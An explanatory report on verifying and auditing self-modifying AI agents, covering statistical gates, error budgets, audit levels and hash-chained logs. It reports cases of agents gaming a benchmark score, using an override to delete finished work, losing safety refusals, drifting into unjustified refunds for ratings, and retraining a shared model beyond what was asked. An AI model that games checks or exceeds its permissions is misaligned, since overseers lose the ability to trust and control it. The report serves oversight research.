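Much of the specification for a neural network is missing because nobody knows how to write it. "Brake for pedestrians" is a clear instruction to a driver, but no formula defines which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. Proof works better when a network's inputs have plain meanings. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) verified properties of experimental networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. The inputs were quantities such as distance, speed and heading, so the researchers could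 state precisely how a network should respond to, say, a distant and much slower aircraft. However, each network had only 300 neurons, and in the worst case the time such checks take grows exponentially with a network's size. For image classifiers, researchers usually prove only that tiny changes to a picture don't change the answer, which doesn't show that the answer is correct.

A contract around a network has the same problem. It can require an airline's agent to confirm a passenger's identity before cancelling a booking, because that is a condition on the order of two actions. No one can yet write a contract that requires the agent to understand what the passenger wanted, so an edit that made the agent worse at understanding passengers could still pass the gate with a valid proof.

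## What happens when AI agents edit themselves?

Most AI agents that edit themselves test the edited version on a set of tasks and keep it if the results are good enough, rather than proving anything about the edit. Researchers have now run enough of these experiments to show how often the edits help, what they break, and how well an agent can predict these effects.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

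In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) began with a simple coding agent built around a frozen language model. The agent had one tool for running commands and another for editing files, which could only replace whole files. It could rewrite its own harness.

In each round, the program picks a parent from an archive of agents, which at the start holds only the original. Another language model reads the logs of the parent's test results and suggests one improvement. The parent makes the suggested change in a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent. The program tests the new agent on ten tasks to check that it can still edit code, and discards it if it can't. An agent that passes attempts 50 more tasks and joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. The most promising agents attempt 200 tasks in all.

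After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of its tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems in Python projects, up from 20.0% for the original agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, success rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The edits were ones a programmer might have made, such as letting the agent view part of a file, replace a single passage, or try several solutions and pick the best.

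The archive forms a family tree, so an auditor can trace the best agent back to the original, one edit at a time. Two agents in that line, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. The program favours high-scoring parents with few working descendants, but can also choose weaker ones. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and always edited the latest working version, the best agent solved only 23.0% of the SWE-bench tasks. When they always edited the highest-scoring agent, the best agent solved 39.7%. Lower-scoring versions do no harm in an isolated test environment, but a system that improved this way in service would have to run them on real work.

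The edits also often broke the ability the agent most needed. Only 51.3% of the new agents in the SWE-bench run could still do basic code editing. In a separate experiment, one version earned a perfect score by defeating the measurement instead of solving the problem.

The improvements also depended partly on the model. When Zhang and colleagues tested the agents with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent had a success rate of 19.0% and the best SWE-bench agent 59.5%. But two other models each gained only a little over one percentage point when used in the best Polyglot agent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements carry over between models, but the Polyglot figures barely support this. An operator who replaces the model would need to retest the old edits.

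Several later systems build on this design. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by all of its descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent, which edits its own tools while it works on a task. With Live-SWE-Agent, a person has no pause between releases to review the new version.

### Can an agent predict what its edits will break?

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, required an agent to predict the effects of each edit. They used GPT-5.4 for all three agents in the study, of which one attempted the tasks, another analysed the results, and a third edited the harness. The tasks were the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2, which an agent carries out by typing commands. The first agent attempted each task twice per round. The editing agent could not change the tests, the logs or the model's settings.

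The editing agent attached a change manifest to every edit, listing the failures that prompted it, their suspected cause, the tasks the edit should fix and the tasks it might break. The program compared these predictions with the next round's results and rolled back edits that had not worked.

In one task, for example, the agent correctly drew an image file it had to produce, then deleted it while tidying up. The prompt already included advice against destroying finished work, so the editing agent changed the command tool to block such deletions. Both attempts at the task succeeded in the next round. But the block had an override, which the agent later used to delete other finished work, and a further edit was needed to close that loophole.

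Ten rounds took about 32 hours and raised success from 69.7% to 77.0%. Progress was uneven, with the score falling from 75.8% to 73.0% before it reached its peak. Lin and colleagues report the best version, which they picked by its score on the same 89 tasks, so luck may account for some of the gain. But the edited harness also helped on those tasks with three other models and two other settings of GPT-5.4, by between 2.3 and 10.1 points. On SWE-bench it made almost no difference, solving 75.6% of tasks against 75.2% for the unedited harness. (The unedited harness, with a single tool, thus did far better than the best Darwin Gödel Machine agent of a year earlier, because the model had improved so much.)

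Lin and colleagues measured the predictions by precision and recall. For broken tasks, precision is the share of tasks on the agent's risk list that broke, and recall is the share of broken tasks that were on the list. For example, if the agent lists eight tasks and nine tasks break, but only one of those nine was on the list, precision is one in eight (12.5%) and recall is one in nine (11.1%). The table gives the actual averages over nine rounds.

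| Prediction | Precision | Precision of random guesses | Recall | Recall of random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks the edits would fix | 33.7% | 6.5% | 51.4% | 10.6% |
| Tasks the edits would break | 11.8% | 5.6% | 11.1% | 5.4% |

Random picks from all 89 tasks have an expected precision equal to the share of tasks that break and an expected recall equal to the share of tasks picked. Judging by the random figures, then, about five tasks broke in a typical round and the agent listed about five. On average, the agent correctly named one broken task every two rounds.

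The agent predicted fixes much better, but the comparison with random guesses overstates its skill. An edit can only fix a task that has been failing, and the agent knew which tasks those were. About 30% of attempts failed at the start, so random guessing among only the failing tasks might reach a precision of around 20%, compared with 6.5% for guessing among all tasks. Chance also limits how well anyone could predict which tasks will break, since some would have failed in the next round even without an edit.

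Even so, reviewers cannot use the agent's risk list to decide what to retest. The agent has detailed records of the failure it is trying to fix. To foresee harm, it would have to work out how its edit affects dozens of tasks that went well, and the failure records do not identify those tasks.

Edits also affect one another. Lin and colleagues tested each part of the final harness separately in the original one. The new memory alone raised success by 5.6 points, the new tools by 3.3, and new code that checks the agent's work between steps by 2.2. These gains add up to 11.1 points, but the complete harness gained only 7.3. The new system prompt alone lowered success by 2.3 points. The measured effect of an edit therefore holds only for the combination of edits it was tested in.

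In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) counted how often an edit fixes one thing and damages another. Their agents wrote new rules for themselves after a failure. With the new rule in force, a program outside the agent's control then replayed up to three sessions that had gone wrong and up to two in which something had gone well. It rejected 383 rules after these replays. Of those, 211 (55%) had fixed the original failure but made something else worse, so a check of that failure alone would have accepted them.

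The 55% is a share of the rejected rules, not of all the rules the agents wrote. Some of the 211 may also have been harmless, since agents vary from run to run and each decision was based on at most five sessions. Harmful rules could also pass if the damage occurred outside the two protected sessions. The gate still seems worthwhile. In all 16 comparisons, agents that edited their own rules with the gate in place completed more work than the same agents without self-editing, although only two of the differences could be distinguished from statistical noise.

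### Losses that pass the gate

*HarnessX* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a stricter gate, which rejects any edit that causes a previously solved task to fail. But the agent attempts each task twice, and the task counts as solved if either attempt succeeds. If an edit lowers the agent's chance of success at a task from 90% to 70%, the chance that at least one of two attempts succeeds falls only from 99% to 91%, so the task will usually still count as solved.

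In one experiment, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled simulated customer service for a telecom company. Over five rounds, the system made five similar edits, each adding another reminder to the agent's instructions. The share of tasks in which the agent complied with the company's rules rose from 89.5% to 100%, then fell to 94.7% as the reminders began to conflict. The sixth reminder cut it to 80.7%.

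A language model that reviewed the edits had identified the previous five as being of the same kind. It approved the sixth anyway, because 41 of the system's 45 earlier predictions had been correct and the gate had recorded no broken tasks. A good history gave limited assurance about the next edit, as with Littlewood and Strigini's run of successful repairs. The system recovered two rounds later by replacing the accumulated reminders with a different structure.

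Chen and colleagues blame the gate's coarse measure, which could not detect small declines in the chance of success. This explains how conflicts could build up unnoticed through the first five edits, but it explains less well why the sixth edit passed, since a 14-point drop on the same measure means that many tasks went from solved to failed.

In the second failure, which lasted longer, Chen and colleagues let the system edit a single harness for GPT-5.4 over 15 rounds, using 103 questions from GAIA, a test of web research and reasoning. The harness scored 73.8% at the start, never did better, and ended at 49.5%. With that many questions, chance could explain a difference of about 8.5 points, but not one of 24. Different questions needed conflicting behaviour, so edits that helped with some made the agent worse at others.

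In a later version, the system could keep several variants of the harness. It sent each question to the variant that had done best on similar questions, and tested each edit only on the questions its variant handled. When an edit improved results on some questions and worsened them on others, the system could create a new variant instead of rejecting the edit. This version's score reached 87.4% and did not decline. It also gives an auditor more to examine, because several harnesses are in use at once and the rule that chooses between them affects every answer.

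Chen and colleagues measured all these scores on the tasks the system had used to develop its edits. They had no held-out test (a set of tasks kept aside until the editing is finished). Some of the improvement to 87.4% may therefore come from fitting the harness to those 103 questions. The decline to 49.5% is stronger evidence, because fitting would have raised that score.

### How many runs reveal a small loss?

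Suppose an agent succeeds 95% of the time, and testers measure this by running 100 tasks once each. The measured rate will vary by chance, and its standard error, the typical size of this variation, is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 100), or about 2.2 percentage points. If an edit lowers the true rate to 94%, the drop is less than half the standard error.

The number of runs needed to detect the drop depends on the error rates the testers will accept. Suppose they allow a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real drop from 95% to 94%. If they run each version n times, the difference between the two measured success rates has a standard error of √((0.95 × 0.05 + 0.94 × 0.06) / n), or about 0.322/√n.

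A test that limits false alarms to 5% must ignore any drop smaller than 1.64 standard errors. For the test to detect a real drop 80% of the time, the drop must exceed that threshold by another 0.84 standard errors, for a total of about 2.49. With n runs of each version, the standard error is 0.322/√n. Detecting a drop of 0.01 therefore requires 2.49 × 0.322/√n = 0.01, which gives about 6,400 runs of each version.

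With 100 runs of each version, the testers would detect the drop about 9% of the time, hardly more often than they would raise a false alarm. Giving both versions the same tasks somewhat reduces the number of runs needed, because it removes the variation caused by differences in task difficulty.

An agent could lose one percentage point with each of ten edits and fall from 95% to 85%, even though each edit would probably pass its own test. Testers can catch this by comparing the latest version with the original baseline as well as with its predecessor. Detecting a ten-point loss takes about 110 runs of each version, far fewer than detecting a one-point loss. A gate could also limit the total loss allowed across all edits.

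### What benchmark results can support

Benchmarks are good at revealing frequent failures. If an edit breaks half of what an agent could do, running a few dozen tasks will show it within hours, before anybody relies on the new version. Benchmarks can also show that a method of editing tends to help on a particular kind of work, especially if researchers repeat the experiment and use a held-out test.

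These benchmark results provide much less evidence about failures that must be rare. If an agent passed every task in Terminal-Bench 2 on both attempts, it would have 178 successes and no failures. By the 3/t rule, this would rule out only failure rates above about 1.7%, or one in 59. Even that bound is optimistic, because two attempts at the same task provide less evidence than attempts at two different tasks.

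Comparing two versions becomes harder as failures become rarer. With the same error limits as before, testers would need about 18,500 runs of each version to detect that an edit had doubled the failure rate from one in a thousand to two in a thousand. They would need about 18.5 million runs of each to detect a change from one in a million to two in a million. A small team can run the first test if each run is a short conversation, but hardly if each run is an hour of work at a command line. High-reliability settings usually require even lower failure rates.

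These calculations also assume that the testers measure the right thing. A coding benchmark measures whether the code works, so an edit can raise the score while worsening something else, such as how the agent responds to a dangerous request.

### Safety decline after ordinary work

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of damage in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They use "misevolution" to mean self-modification that leads to unintended harm, even without an attacker.

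In an experiment by Shao and colleagues, a coding agent based on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through ordinary programming problems for three rounds and saved notes on strategies that had helped. The agent refused 99.4% of requests to write harmful code before the experiment and 54.4% with its notes available, though its weights had not changed. The researchers compared the agent with and without its notes, so it is unclear whether the advice in them caused the drop or whether any long text about programming would have had the same effect.

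In another experiment, a program repeatedly changed an agent's workflow to improve its coding. The agent refused 36.3% of harmful requests before the changes and 5.6% afterwards. The final workflow produced three answers and selected the best one. The selection step favoured detailed answers, and when somebody asked for harmful code, the most detailed answer was often the most harmful. A reviewer could have understood every step of the workflow without noticing this problem.

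Safety can decline gradually or suddenly. In models that trained themselves, safety scores fell steadily over 200 training steps. A simulated customer service agent with a memory remained stable for 50 rounds. Then it granted an unjustified refund, received a high rating, and began to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings. By round 60, its share of unsafe answers had jumped. An inspection at round 50 would have given no warning of this. Each check used only ten test questions, so the exact size of the jump is uncertain.

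Simple remedies helped only partly. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its notes as references, not rules, it refused 66.9% of harmful requests, far below the original 99.4%. Telling the agent with the edited workflow to consider safety when selecting an answer raised its refusal rate from 5.6% to 13.1%.

Both the notes and the new workflow would have passed a gate that tested only coding ability. Developers can add safety tests, but only for properties they think of in advance, and each additional property requires enough runs to detect a decline.

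### An agent that retrained its own model

The researchers kept the weights frozen in all but the self-training experiments above. The AI security company Irregular reported in *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (2026) that an agent with enough access can change its weights on its own initiative.

Irregular ran a coding agent and a separate application on the same open-weights model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download and alter. The application translated plain English into a query language that the researchers had invented, and at first it got every test query wrong. The researchers told the agent that users were getting incorrect answers and asked it to fix the problem, but they did not tell it to train or replace anything. The agent identified the shared model as the cause, trained it further, and installed the new version, which both the application and future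 copies of the agent would then run on.

Retraining was a reasonable engineering fix, since the model could not have known an invented language. The researchers had also given the agent everything it needed, including the weights, the training tools and the means to install a new model. Agents were more likely to propose retraining when they had the weights and training tools, and less likely when there was an obvious way to fix the problem in the application itself. More capable models proposed it even without a hint in the task or the code, but they were less reliable at carrying it out.

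The new weights could include changes beyond the repair. In further tests, Irregular showed that a retrained model could memorize sensitive information and later reproduce it without access to the source, and that retraining by an agent could remove a refusal the model had previously learned. Both changes affected every application and agent that used the shared model, including those whose operators had no part in the repair.

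An operator may have good reasons for letting an agent train models and for letting it install software. Irregular points out that the two permissions together allow lasting changes that nobody separately approved. It recommends that operators decide explicitly whether an agent may modify the model at all, and evaluate and approve any new model before using it. Lin and colleagues avoided the problem by giving their editing agent no way to change the model.

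## What would an audit of a changing system have to examine?

If an audit takes 30 days and the system changes every day, the auditors' report describes a version that is 30 changes old. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose outside audits of the companies that build the most capable AI models, and warn that an accurate finding may become misleading within days or weeks. They estimate that a basic audit takes at least a few weeks and costs $300,000 to $600,000. At the lower price, auditing every daily version would cost about $110 million a year, and about 30 audits would be under way at any time.

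An operator could hold back each version until auditors had finished examining it. With one team of auditors, the system would then change about 12 times a year and be static software between changes. If the operator does not wait, auditors have to examine the process that produces the versions and judge how reliably it rejects bad changes. This gives less information about any one version, but the auditors' conclusion can remain valid after the next edit.

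### What an audit of the process covers

Auditors need to know what the system may change. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) describes a system that may edit only the parts of its harness on a fixed list. *SafeEvolve* (2026) describes one that changes a single part at a time, tests the old and new harness on the same tasks, and stores each accepted edit with the evidence for it and the data needed to undo it. If performance later drops, investigators have few possible causes to check. Auditors should also check that such limits work, for example by having the system try to edit a file not on the list.

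Auditors also need to know who can change the gate. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), an agent rewrites the harness that runs it, so it could remove safety restrictions or find a way to obtain test answers directly. The researchers therefore kept every safeguard, including the isolated test environments and a scan for cheating, in parts that the agent could not modify. Some systems need to correct their own tests, because tests can be wrong. The system in *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* may do so only when its tests disagree with real-world results, and these corrections follow different rules from ordinary edits. Auditors should ask about people's permissions too, since an engineer in a hurry can loosen a gate as easily as an agent can.

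*Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) notes that a system that keeps whichever edits score best can overfit to its tests or forget things it could do before. Auditors therefore need held-out tests. Brundage and colleagues recommend that companies agree not to view, keep or train on the auditors' test material without consent, and that auditors add recognisable data to it to detect later use. The tests can also leak through logs, because a self-modifying agent that can read the records of its own audit can save notes about the questions.

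### When is a new full review necessary?

A gate usually tests one edit at a time, but edits that are safe separately may be unsafe together. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent whose prompt lists the people allowed to use certain bank accounts. One edit adds Bob to the list, and another adds a new account to the agent's memory. Either edit alone is harmless, but together they give Bob access to an account that nobody meant him to have.

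The researchers looked for such cases using existing methods for editing memory, prompts, skills and tools, and did not design any edit to cause harm. They considered only pairs in which each edit was safe and useful by itself. In a simulated bank, 22 of 157 pairs (14%) were unsafe together, compared with 19 of 1,243 (1.5%) on a much broader set of tasks. They also found 18 sets of three edits that were unsafe together even though each edit and each pair was safe. The researchers assembled these combinations for the experiment, so the percentages do not measure how often the problem would occur in a working system.

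Testing the whole harness after each edit would not catch every dangerous combination of items, because a combination causes no harm until a task uses all the items in it. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. An agent with ten saved items each in its memory, its instructions and its tools has 1,300 combinations that draw one item from each of two or all three components, and one more item adds 120. Zhang and colleagues built a monitor that checks a suspect combination when a task activates it, before the agent acts. The monitor reduced the failure rate to at most 1.27%, and had to check between a fifth and a third of the agent's actions.

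A full review should therefore cover all the edits since the last one, and the operator should decide in advance what triggers it. Obvious triggers are a new model, a change to the gate or its tests, a new permission, and a serious incident. A fixed number of accepted edits should also trigger a review, because small losses and interactions can build up without any single notable change. Brundage and colleagues suggest that each certificate list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and lapse or drop to a lower grade when one of them changes materially. They acknowledge that there is no agreed definition of a material change yet.

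A changing system needs monitoring in use between reviews. Brundage and colleagues propose more frequent checks for the things that change faster. Auditors would examine a company's management and safety culture once or twice a year, and its new releases as they happen. Software would continuously monitor the system's behaviour and configuration. For an agent that edits its own harness, nearly everything of interest needs continuous monitoring.

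### Why repeated looking spoils ordinary tests

The gate can give wrong results even if nobody tampers with it. If an edit has no effect and testers compare the two versions with a conventional statistical test, they might accept a 5% chance of a false positive. That rate applies if they fix the number of runs in advance and check the result once. If they check ten times at regular intervals and stop as soon as the test shows a difference, the chance rises to about 19%. If they keep adding runs and checking indefinitely, they will eventually get a false positive. Automated gates are especially prone to this error because checking the score after every run takes no extra effort.

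A long series of edits causes a similar problem even if testers look at each edit only once. If 100 useless edits each have a 5% chance of passing, five will pass on average, and the chance that at least one passes is over 99%.

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies automatic rules for approving a manufacturer's updates. Such a rule might accept an update that improves one measure and makes the others at most slightly worse. If the rule compares each update only with the previous version, the small losses can add up, as they can with an agent's edits. Comparing each update with the original version limits the total loss, but the software could still lose every improvement made since then.

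Drug researchers call this kind of gradual decline "bio-creep". It occurred regularly in Feng and colleagues' simulations when the approval rule did not control errors across the whole series of updates. Rules that controlled these errors limited the decline and still approved most of the useful updates.

### E-values and error budgets

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of control to self-modifying systems. It requires statistical evidence that an edit helps, rather than the proof a Gödel machine requires. The test for accepting an edit can measure this evidence with an e-value, which works like a gambler's winnings from betting that the edit helps.

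The gambler starts with $1 and bets that the new version is better. The gate runs both versions on the same task. The gambler's money grows by a fifth if only the new version succeeds, shrinks by a fifth if only the old one does, and otherwise stays the same. When the edit is useless, the gambler cannot make money on average. The chance of ever reaching $40 is then at most one in 40, because otherwise a gambler who stopped at $40 would make money on average.

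The gambler's money is the e-value. Testers can check it after every task and stop at any time, because the one-in-40 limit applies to the whole game, however long it lasts.

To control errors across many edits, the operator divides an error budget among them. With a total budget of 5%, edit number k might get a share of 0.05/(k(k+1)). Because 1/(k(k+1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), the shares add up to at most 5%, however many edits follow. An edit passes if its e-value is at least the reciprocal of its share. The last column of the table assumes that the new version wins 60% of the comparisons in which exactly one version succeeds.

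| Edit | Share of the budget | E-value needed | Approximate number of such comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 40 | 183 |
| 2 | 0.83% | 120 | 238 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 2,200 | 382 |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 202,000 | 607 |
| 1,000 | 0.000005% | 20 million | 835 |

The hundredth edit needs an e-value of about 202,000, roughly 5,000 times the 40 needed for the first. But it needs only about 3.3 times as many comparisons. Each win multiplies the e-value, so the number of comparisons needed grows with the logarithm of the e-value.

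With this budget, the chance that the system ever accepts an edit that fails to improve the measured score is at most 5%, even if it uses all its earlier results to choose new edits. This guarantee depends on conditions that auditors can check. The operator must freeze the new version and the scoring rule before drawing fresh test data. Every tested edit must count towards k, including rejected ones, and restarting the program must not reset k to 1. The system must be unable to alter the gate, the test data or the record of the budget. Changing the scoring rule requires a new argument for the guarantee.

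### What statistical gates have achieved

In one experiment, Wu and colleagues had a system adjust a program that calculates areas under curves, and simulated 2,000 histories of 40 proposed changes each. A quick check of eight comparisons let through at least one harmful change in 76.5% of the histories. The gate let through none, and the final program solved 77.7% of its tasks instead of 75.8%, but the gate needed nine times as many comparisons. A simpler gate that allowed every edit the full 5% also made no errors, and needed fewer comparisons than the first gate.

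The error budget made more difference in another set of simulations, where it reduced the share of histories with a wrong acceptance from 3–4% to 0.2% or less. But nearly all the wrong acceptances it prevented were of edits that had no effect, and it also blocked more of the useful edits. An edit that won 55% of its comparisons had a 29% chance of passing an ordinary 5% gate within 512 comparisons, but less than a 5% chance as the tenth edit under a shared budget.

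The researchers also tried the method on an image classifier, this time with a conventional test applied once to a fixed number of images. The gate accepted one change, which raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points. It rejected another that had looked slightly better during development but was no better on 25,000 fresh draws. These two decisions are weak evidence of how a gate would perform over hundreds.

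Auditors should recalculate a gate's decisions themselves. In a 2026 revision, Wu and colleagues stopped counting some acceptances they had reported earlier, because the published statistical bounds did not support them.

The guarantee's main weakness for high-reliability settings is that it applies to an average score. An edit can raise the average while making a rare disaster more likely, and Wu and colleagues do not claim to limit such losses.

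A gate may also become unable to confirm improvements as a system approaches perfection. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a gate that accepts an edit only if its gains on tasks the agent has been failing outweigh the possible losses on the others. Suppose an agent fails 5% of its tasks, the gate tolerates an average change of three percentage points on the rest, and measurement errors add two more. Once the agent's average score reaches about 95%, which is far below what high-reliability settings require, the gate cannot confirm any further improvement, because the possible losses are as large as the room left for gains. A rule that measures each edit's actual losses can go further, but it may need more and more testing as the gains get smaller.

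### SEA

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes SEA, a more elaborate system from JPMorgan Chase. SEA keeps its language model frozen and changes only its harness and a small component that chooses between strategies. For each decision, it issues a certificate that records the outcome and how much of the error budget that decision used, so an auditor can follow the budget from one certificate to the next.

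Auditors should also check the arithmetic behind the budget. SEA divides the budget by a formula whose shares shrink more slowly than 0.05/(k(k+1)), so later edits face a somewhat less strict test. Sengupta found that with an obvious version of this formula, the shares would have added up to 1.69 times the budget, raising the 5% limit to about 8.5%.

Sengupta tested SEA on 52 programming problems from SWE-bench. With most of its algorithms switched on, an agent based on GPT-5.5 solved 34 problems, compared with 29 when they were off. An agent based on GLM 5.2 solved 28, compared with 24. Sengupta left the gate for harness edits out of these runs, so the gains are not evidence that the gate works. Each round with the gate took about 90 minutes, which was the reason for omitting it, compared with seven minutes for all the other scheduled algorithms together.

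When Sengupta ran the gate by itself, it accepted no edits, so the agent kept the same setup that had solved 29 problems, yet this time it solved 36. If luck can account for a difference of seven problems, it could also account for gains of four or five.

Some of SEA's guarantees remain unproved. Other researchers have proved results about the separate statistical methods, but Sengupta only conjectures that the error limit holds when an agent's edits change the data that the gate uses to judge them. SEA corrects for this with a number for how strongly the data respond to an edit, but nobody can estimate that number reliably while the system runs. Medical software has a related problem even if its updates do not affect the patients. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that the usual methods for controlling errors over a series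 of updates assume that the data keep coming from the same source.

SEA's gate can also tolerate a small loss from each edit, which would let bio-creep back in.

### Assurance that changes with the system

Some researchers propose dynamic certification, in which regulators approve particular uses in particular settings and extend or shorten the list as evidence comes in. They might first allow a delivery drone to fly only over a closed industrial park, with people supervising every flight, and add public routes later. This suits a drone that stays the same while people learn more about it. If the drone rewrites its own navigation software, much of its flight record comes from earlier versions, and regulators need a rule for withdrawing routes as well as adding them.

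A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. In a dynamic safety case, some of the evidence comes from measurements taken while the system is in use. For example, a company might claim that its customer service agent rarely grants unjustified refunds, and have staff check 200 refunds a week. If they find more than two unjustified ones, the claim and every conclusion that depends on it lapse until someone has investigated. The simulated agent that suddenly began granting unjustified refunds after 50 trouble-free rounds would probably have failed such a check soon afterwards.

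*Perpetual Assurances for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Weyns, Bencomo and colleagues, 2019) proposes that when software adjusts itself to changing conditions, people and the system should keep producing new evidence and arguments together for as long as the system is in use. Involving the system makes sense because it can take measurements much faster than people can. But auditors cannot rely on those measurements if the system can also edit the code that takes them.

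*Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) found that aviation's practical guidance for the period after approval was still vague, or left the work to developers and operators. It proposes continuing safety checks once a system is in service, including monitoring for drift and oversight of retraining.

### Access and independence

Auditors need to see a process to examine it, and published material rarely shows enough, even for research systems. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate scientific research. Developers had released the code for 83% of the systems, but they had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run for only 38%.

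Brundage and colleagues define four levels of audit by how much the auditors can see and how much they must take on trust. The dates in the table are the group's estimates from January 2026. For the two highest levels, the group assumed that companies and governments would soon invest in the necessary methods.

| Level | Length | What auditors can use | Rough cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
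| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the system, from outside, and some internal information | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| 2 | At least several months | Some of the system's internals, samples of logs, safety documents and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3 | Several years | All models and records, with continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
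| 4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Level 1 is too weak for a self-modifying system because the auditors do not confirm that the version they tested is the one in use. Auditors start checking this at level 2. At level 3, certificates lose their status automatically after a material change, which is close to what a system with daily edits would need.

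The proposal concerns companies that develop their own models. A hospital that runs an agent on another company's model may be unable to give auditors access to the model, or even to tell them when it last changed. The hospital's contract would have to require the supplier to allow that access and report changes.

Auditors must also be independent of the company they examine. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company and would not let their pay depend on the findings. They doubt this is enough if the company still chooses and pays its auditors, because the auditors may hope to be hired again. They want researchers to find other ways to pay for audits.

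They also recommend test environments in which the company cannot watch or influence the tests. With a self-modifying system, the auditors also have to prevent the agent from watching or influencing them.

### Does a process audit only certify paperwork?

A company can have a written policy, an approval committee and minutes of every meeting, and still approve bad edits. Critics can therefore object that auditing the process certifies the paperwork without examining the system. Brundage and colleagues themselves warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise".

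Auditors can answer much of this objection by testing what the process does. In an isolated copy of the system, they can mix deliberately harmful edits with ordinary ones and count how many of the harmful edits the gate stops. If they insert 60 and the gate stops them all, the 3/t rule gives 95% confidence that it misses no more than 5% of such edits. The gate may still miss a larger share of the kinds of harmful edits that the auditors did not think of.

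Auditors can also choose past versions at random and examine each one thoroughly. This will reveal a process that often goes wrong, but it is a poor way to find rare failures. If one version in 100 has a serious fault, a random sample of 30 has a 26% chance of including a faulty one. For a 95% chance, auditors would have to examine about 300.

Aviation regulators also rely heavily on process, but the process they examine includes human review of the finished program before it flies. A self-modifying system, even with an excellent gate, would still run versions that no person has examined. If one bad version could kill someone before the next check, auditors should also require a limit that holds for every version, such as a monitor that the system cannot edit.

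## What can change logs and version control prove, and what do they miss?

Auditors can examine a past version of a system only if the operator kept it, and their findings are useful only if that version is the one that ran. Software teams use version control to store successive states of a project and a record of each change. This gives strong evidence of what changed in the files it covers, but much weaker evidence of who or what made the change and why. By itself, version control cannot show that the rest of the system stayed the same.

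### How a hash chain exposes an altered record

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code of fixed length, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and a slightly different file gives a completely different one, so the hash works as a fingerprint. Git, the most widely used version control program, stores every file under its hash. Each saved version of a project is a "commit", which contains the author's name, the time, a message, a hash covering all the files and the hash of the previous commit, called its parent. Git then calculates a hash of the commit itself. In an example from Git's documentation, the parent of the third commit, 1a410ef, is cac0cab, whose parent is fdf4fc3. As the programmer Ciro Santilli notes, the time and the parent are part of what Git hashes, so nobody can change the time of an old commit without changing every commit after it.

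As a simplified example, suppose a bedside monitor adjusts its alarm limit every night and logs the new value with a fingerprint. The monitor adds the previous entry's fingerprint to the new limit, multiplies the sum by 37 and keeps the last three digits. The first entry has no previous fingerprint to add, so a limit of 180 gives 180 × 37 = 6,660, and the fingerprint is 660.

| Night | Original limit | Original fingerprint | Limit after tampering | Recalculated fingerprint |
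|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 660 | 180 | 660 |
| 2 | 165 | 525 | 150 | 970 |
| 3 | 130 | 235 | 130 | 700 |

A patient dies on the second night with a heart rate of 160, and the alarm stays silent because the limit is 165. Somebody later changes the 165 to 150, to suggest that the alarm sounded and the nurses ignored it. The entry no longer matches its fingerprint, because 150 gives 970, not 525. If the forger corrects the fingerprint, the third entry no longer follows from the second. The forger can recalculate the third entry to make the log consistent, but the log will then end in 700 instead of 235. Anyone who wrote down 235 beforehand can tell that somebody has rewritten the log.

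The chain therefore protects the log only if someone keeps a copy of the latest fingerprint where the forger can't change it. It also doesn't ensure that an entry was true when it was logged. If the monitor had used 165 but logged 150 that night, the chain would preserve the false entry.

Three digits are far too few for real use, because a forger could easily find another input with the same result. A limit of 1,165 on the second night, for example, would also give 525. Git's *Hash function transition* requires a hash function for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash, or a second input that matches a given one. Git originally used SHA-1, but in 2017 researchers produced two different documents with the same SHA-1 hash. The project chose a stronger function, SHA-256, in late 2018. In *Add SHA-256 by default as a breaking change*, brian m. carlson (2025) wrote that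 Git 3.0 would make SHA-256 the default.

### Who made the change

Git takes the author's name from the settings on the author's computer, where anyone can type any name. A digital signature is better evidence because it shows that the signer had access to a secret key. The signer uses that key to calculate a code from the commit, and anyone with the matching public key can check the code. If an agent works under an engineer's account and can use the engineer's key, an auditor cannot tell its commits from the engineer's.

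Operators can give each agent its own key, and give the gate another that the agents cannot use. An auditor could then see which agent proposed an edit and that the gate approved it. But a self-modifying agent may keep the same key while its code changes every day, so a useful record would also include the hash of the version that proposed the edit.

### Why the agent made the change

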